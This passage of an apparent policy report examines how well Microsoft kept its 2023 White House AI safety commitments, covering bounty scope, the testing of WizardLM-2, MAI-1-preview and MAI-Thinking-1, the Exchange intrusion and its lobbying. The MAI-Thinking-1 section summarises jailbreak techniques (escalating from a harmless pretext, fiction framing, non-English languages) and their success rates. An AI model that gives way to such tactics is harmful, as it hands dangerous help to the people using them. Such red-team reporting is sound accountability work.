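Microsoft's bounty typically pays nothing to an outside researcher who gets Copilot to give hard-to-find help with a biological weapon. Microsoft invites researchers to report such cases as "AI derived harm" and may investigate them. But a flaw needs a severity rating of at least "moderate" to qualify for the bounty, and Microsoft doesn't give content-related issues a severity rating. Yet biological and chemical risks were the first item on the White House's list for red teaming. Microsoft also excluded content-related issues from a separate bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot that it ran in February and March 2026.

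The program does pay for reports of some attacks specific to AI. If hidden instructions make Copilot reveal another user's data, the person who reports the flaw can earn up to $8,000. The top award for conventional flaws, such as code injection, is $30,000.

Microsoft does not seem to have answered Stein-Perlman directly. The nearest thing to an answer is a June 2024 post, published shortly before the anniversary, which argued that jailbreaks should be rated only by their consequences (Microsoft, 2024). Microsoft considered the harm limited if a jailbreak shows harmful content to a single user, but more serious if it sets off automated actions or reaches other people.

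This makes sense for ordinary computer security, where the aim is to protect users from attackers. It works less well for dangerous knowledge, because a single user who learns how to make a weapon can be enough to cause harm.

Microsoft is not unusual in leaving jailbreaks out of scope. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that only a minority of vendors include them. Companies might hesitate to do so, according to the paper, because flaws in AI often involve systems that behave differently from one attempt to the next, which makes reports hard to classify and fix.

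Microsoft therefore kept the bounty commitment as the White House wrote it, but a score of two out of two is generous. If the first point required rewards for reports of unsafe behavior, Microsoft would score 21 points, or 70%, and still rank fourth.

### What a new scoring might find

Microsoft has disclosed more since the end of 2024, and by the study's own criteria it would probably gain two points today.

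The more certain of the two points is the one for sharing information with government. OpenAI and Anthropic got it because they had signed memoranda giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Microsoft signed a memorandum with the same body, now called CAISI, in May 2026.

Microsoft probably earned the point for external red teaming, but this is less certain. The criterion requires a description of what the outside testers did, and Microsoft gives little detail about its work with eighteen outside organizations. But if one public event was enough for Cohere, this should be enough for Microsoft.

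With both points, Microsoft would score 24 of 30, or 80%, the same as Anthropic in 2024. That is a rough estimate, and it doesn't imply a higher rank, because other companies have also published more since then.

A third point, for empowering trust and safety teams, is arguable. The number of cases Microsoft's reviewers handle suggests they have resources, but the criterion also requires authority, which case counts don't show.

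Microsoft still seems unlikely to earn the point for risk coverage. It now says that it tracks loss-of-control risks, but the point requires red teaming in every area on the White House list, including self-replication. Anyone rescoring the company would also probably replace Phi-4 with a more recent flagship model. All seven indicators on public reporting would then depend on that model's documentation, so Microsoft could lose points as well as gain them.

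### Promises too vague to check

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty in scoring companies to how the commitments were written. Their main example is the seventh White House commitment, in which companies "commit generally" to advancing privacy, protecting children and similar goals. The White House did not say what would count as enough. Even the seemingly concrete commitment to red teaming set no minimum amount.

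The commitments lacked specific standards, so the researchers had to set their own. For protecting children, they looked for steps such as partnerships with organizations that fight child sexual abuse material, and Microsoft got the point for working with one, Thorn. They gave credit for such steps even if a company's other conduct worked against the goal. Meta, for example, got the same point although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A different team could reasonably have set a different standard and given Microsoft a different score. The researchers question whether commitments this general are meaningful.

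Several people told Transformer that voluntary commitments were a good first step because they were faster and more flexible than legislation. Vague wording might also have made it easier for seven competing companies to agree. But a company can hardly break a promise to "advance" something, so keeping that promise isn't much of an achievement.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and what evidence would show a company had met it. They also want commitments to fit each company's role. Microsoft both trains models and sells another developer's, and the White House text does not distinguish between the two. They want companies to report publicly on each commitment, for example after six months, and point to Anthropic's web page, which lists its commitments next to the actions it has taken, as an example to follow. Such a page gives outsiders specific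 claims to check, though it doesn't prove that a company kept its word.

Microsoft's own document shows that it could make more precise promises in 2023. Its pledge on image records, for example, named a product, an action and a date that outsiders could check. Without that kind of detail, outsiders have less to check. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that even when companies say their red teaming was comprehensive, the public doesn't know what they tested for or what they found.

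## What Microsoft's model releases, security record and lobbying show

In July 2023, Microsoft promised that outside experts would test its highly capable models before release. Three of the models it has released since then help show whether it kept its promises. Microsoft disclosed almost nothing about how it tested WizardLM-2 and MAI-1-preview. It disclosed far more about MAI-Thinking-1, including that it had left out structured tests for dangerous capabilities.

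| Question | WizardLM-2 (April 2024) | MAI-1-preview (August 2025) | MAI-Thinking-1 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did outside experts test it before release? | None reported | None mentioned in the announcement | Yes, unnamed vendors |
| Did the tests cover dangerous capabilities? | None reported | None mentioned in the announcement | Cyber misuse in part, but no structured tests |
| Did Microsoft publish red-teaming results? | None reported | None in the announcement | Yes, in the technical report but not in the model card |
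| Did the promise of outside testing apply? | Probably not | Arguably | Probably |

### WizardLM-2

In mid-April 2024 a team at Microsoft Research Asia published the language model WizardLM-2 for anyone to download, and Microsoft deleted it within hours. In an apology posted on 16 April and reproduced in Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* (2024), the team said it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks whether a model produces abusive or otherwise harmful text. It said it hadn't released a model for months and was unfamiliar with the new release process.

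Several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it elsewhere by the time Microsoft deleted it, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Microsoft declined to comment to the outlet.

An employee told The Information that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must approve any AI model before publication, according to an extract in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024). If the employee was right, this rule was stricter than the one Microsoft had disclosed in October 2023, which covered only some frontier models. But a research team was still able to publish a model without following it.

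The promise of outside testing probably didn't apply to WizardLM-2, because it covers foundation models that Microsoft trains itself. WizardLM-2 was a fine-tuned version of Mixtral-8x22B, a model from the French company Mistral AI, as OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* noted. But commitment 1 begins with a broader promise, with no capability threshold, that Microsoft would "continue to test its AI systems prior to release".

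WizardLM-2 is a lapse under this broader promise, although the promise does not specify which tests Microsoft must run, and the team may have run others. Microsoft also acted quickly once it noticed the mistake. However, testing after release can't replace testing beforehand when anyone can download the model.

### MAI-1-preview

On 28 August 2025, Microsoft AI, the division led by Mustafa Suleyman, announced MAI-1-preview, its first foundation model trained entirely in-house (*Two in-house models in support of our mission*, 2025). It had trained the model on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The public could try the model on LMArena, a website where users compare answers from different models, and "trusted testers" could apply for direct access. Microsoft AI planned to start using it for some text tasks in the Copilot assistant within weeks.

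The announcement does not mention red teaming, dangerous capabilities or a model card. The testing it describes was meant to give Microsoft AI early feedback on where the model performed well and how to improve it. LMArena's users can show which answers people prefer, but they are no substitute for experts who test whether the model will help with weapons or cyberattacks.

Unlike WizardLM-2, MAI-1-preview was clearly a foundation model that Microsoft had trained itself. Whether it was "highly capable" is less clear. It ranked about 13th on LMArena, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Unveils First In-House MAI Models*, so it did not advance the frontier. But models had improved so much since 2023 that it was probably better than the original GPT-4, Microsoft's own example of a highly capable model. Microsoft could also argue that a preview is not yet a release, although this is less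 convincing once the model answers questions from Copilot users.

Commitment 10 is easier to apply because it covers the foundation models Microsoft trains and releases, whether or not they are highly capable. It requires a list of unsupported uses and a red-teaming summary, and Microsoft AI's announcement included neither.

### MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI published much more about its next major language model. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report of more than 100 pages, describes two rounds of red teaming.

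In the first, Microsoft AI's safety researchers and outside annotators ran more than 2,170 scenarios during the model's development. Each scenario lasted five to ten conversational turns, because a model that refuses at first may give in later. The testers often succeeded by starting with a harmless pretext and gradually asking for more, or by presenting a harmful request as fiction. Microsoft AI used the results to retrain the model, and the success rate of attacks in its priority categories fell by roughly 22%. If that is a relative fall, as seems likely, attacks still succeeded at more than three-quarters of the original rate.

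For the second round, Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside vendors tested the model independently of its developers. They looked at automated attacks, cyber misuse, harm to mental health, and languages other than English. In Yoruba, Burmese, Khmer and several other languages, the model answered requests that it reliably refused in English. Microsoft AI added training data in those languages, which closed much but not all of the gap.

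This is good evidence of outside testing, although Microsoft AI doesn't name the vendors or separate their findings from those of Microsoft's own team. However, Microsoft AI wrote that structured evaluations of dangerous capabilities and "uplift" were "out of scope for this release", which is evidence against testing in those areas. Uplift means how much a model adds to someone's ability to do harm. Microsoft AI gave no reason next to that statement.

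It did measure whether the model refuses requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model did better than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at refusing dangerous requests while answering harmless ones. But a refusal test doesn't show what a user could get from the model if the refusals fail, which is what an uplift test measures.

In Microsoft AI's own tests, the most sophisticated jailbreaks succeeded against its model 26.8% of the time. The rates for rival models from OpenAI and Anthropic were similar, between about 25% and 32%. These attacks covered many kinds of harm, so the success rate for weapons requests alone could be different. Because jailbreaks can get past a model's refusals, good refusal scores cannot replace a test of the model's underlying knowledge.

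Microsoft AI also left tool use out of its first round of red teaming, even though it had trained the model to use tools and promoted its ability to do software work. Microsoft's 2026 transparency report nevertheless listed "agentic risks" among the main risks its teams had identified for this model. Microsoft's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a later catalog entry for customers, warns that Microsoft has not evaluated the model for fully autonomous work on untrusted content without human oversight or other controls.

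If GPT-4 is the benchmark, it is hard to argue that MAI-Thinking-1 was not "highly capable". The model scored 97% on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition for high school students, which is far beyond what GPT-4 could do in 2023. Human raters preferred its answers to those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 49% to 45%, though they preferred the larger Claude Opus 4.6 to Microsoft's model by 52% to 43%. Microsoft could still say that the model was not "highly capable", since it describes it as medium-sized and compares it mainly with others in its class.

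The White House commitments probably apply as well. In his September 2023 Senate testimony, Brad Smith said they covered models that exceed "currently released systems like OpenAI's GPT-4" (Microsoft), which suggests that the threshold stays at GPT-4's level. The missing evaluations concern risks on the White House's red-teaming list, so they matter under both sets of promises.

Microsoft may have run further tests later. It first offered the model to selected customers in June 2026, and Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) announced a public preview on 12 August. In its transparency report, Microsoft mentions "broader testing" between the two stages but gives no results for dangerous capabilities. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) had already set capability thresholds for weapons, offensive cyber operations, advanced autonomy, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

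Microsoft did better on documentation. Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* contains no safety results and leaves several fields empty, including the acceptable use policy, but it directs readers to the technical report. Commitment 10 does not require red-teaming results to appear in a model card, so the technical report should count. The later catalog entry lists unsuitable uses for the model, which Microsoft had also promised to document.

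### The GPT-4 test in India

WizardLM-2 was apparently not the only release to bypass a safety board. In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that Microsoft had quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without clearance from its joint safety board with OpenAI. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), a summary of the investigation, adds that OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's board of directors, learned of the test informally after a board meeting.

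Microsoft changed its account of whether GPT-4 was involved in its chatbot tests. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney*, from early 2023, quotes a company statement that it began testing a chat feature based on "earlier models" in India in late 2020. That may be true of the first tests, and it doesn't rule out GPT-4 in later ones. But a Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, told The New York Times that GPT-4 was not involved, and the company later confirmed that it was, according to Madhyamam.

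The test took place before July 2023, so it did not break the commitments Microsoft made that month, but it weakens some of the evidence Microsoft offered afterwards. Microsoft said in its October 2023 summit paper that the joint board had reviewed GPT-4. That may well be true even if people in India used the model first, but a pre-release review protects users only if it takes place before they get access.

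### The Exchange Online intrusion

In July 2023, the same month it made the commitments, Microsoft disclosed that Chinese state hackers had broken into its email service. TechTarget reported that they had stolen a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in. This let them read email at 22 organizations, including US federal agencies. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was among the targets, according to Claims Journal (2024).

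In April 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that examined major cyberattacks, concluded that the 2023 Microsoft Exchange intrusion was preventable and blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors by Microsoft (quoted in Schneier on Security, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*, 2024). It also called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and in need of an overhaul. According to Claims Journal, the board found that Microsoft had given too little priority to security investment and rigorous risk management.

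The board's findings do not show that Microsoft broke its AI cybersecurity promise. The hackers broke in before Microsoft made the promise, and they took email, not AI models. Commitment 6 covers AI products through specific controls, such as encrypted model weights and an internal inventory of AI systems. The board's findings are too general to establish whether Microsoft had those controls.

In its July document, Microsoft promised to "continue to employ strong identity and access control" for its AI environments. Hackers had just defeated the company's identity controls for email, which casts doubt on how strong its existing controls were. AI services also depend on such controls, and encryption offers limited protection for model weights if an intruder can pass as an authorized user.

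By 2026 Microsoft reported that it had improved how it handles access credentials and sensitive data in AI development through tighter access controls and automated scanning. These changes address a similar weakness, but Microsoft doesn't present them as a response to the board or give results that outsiders could check.

The Copilot audit-log flaw is more direct evidence about AI security. Microsoft had promised to monitor its AI systems for unauthorized access to data, but the main log failed to do this. A separate logging system had recorded the activity, so Microsoft was able to investigate, and it then fixed the flaw.

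### Support for licensing and other rules

Microsoft initially did what it had promised on legislation. On 12 September 2023, less than eight weeks after the White House event, Smith testified to a Senate subcommittee about a legislative framework proposed by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, which included an independent oversight body that would license AI according to risk. Smith said Microsoft supported this approach, though many important details still needed work.

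Smith also proposed requiring safety brakes in AI systems that control critical infrastructure. Operators would have to test the brakes regularly and run the systems only in licensed data centers. He acknowledged that few such systems existed but argued that this was no excuse for delay.

Smith's know-your-customer proposal would have required developers of highly capable models to use licensed cloud providers. He also suggested requiring companies that bid for federal contracts to attest that they follow standards based on the NIST framework. That requirement would have turned one of Microsoft's voluntary promises into a condition of selling to the government.

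The public registry of high-risk systems was less prominent. Smith gave safety brakes and know-your-customer duties as examples of areas where federal rules seemed particularly appropriate, but not the registry.

Microsoft's emphasis had changed by 2026. When it discusses regulation in its transparency report, Microsoft does not mention licensing, know-your-customer rules or a registry. It notes concern that "overly broad or prescriptive regulation" could slow innovation and adoption, but also that persistent gaps in regulation could undermine trust. Its stated priorities are now to help customers comply, develop common standards and make the rules of different jurisdictions work together. It had analyzed more than 100 enacted or proposed laws for this purpose.

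On this evidence, Microsoft's public support for licensing faded, but the company did not reverse its position. Leaving a proposal out of a transparency report, which is not a record of lobbying, is much weaker evidence of a reversal than opposing a bill would be. Still, Microsoft promised to "support the development" of three kinds of rules that the United States had yet to adopt, and if it still wanted them, it could be expected to say so in its main public account of AI governance.

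Other governments' rules were already affecting what Microsoft published. Microsoft says that, with its image model MAI-Image-1, it was among the first companies to publish both a model card and a training data summary under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It also published data summaries before a California law on training data took effect. But in the June 2026 model card for MAI-Thinking-1, a model then open only to selected customers, Microsoft AI marked the data summary as "not supplied".
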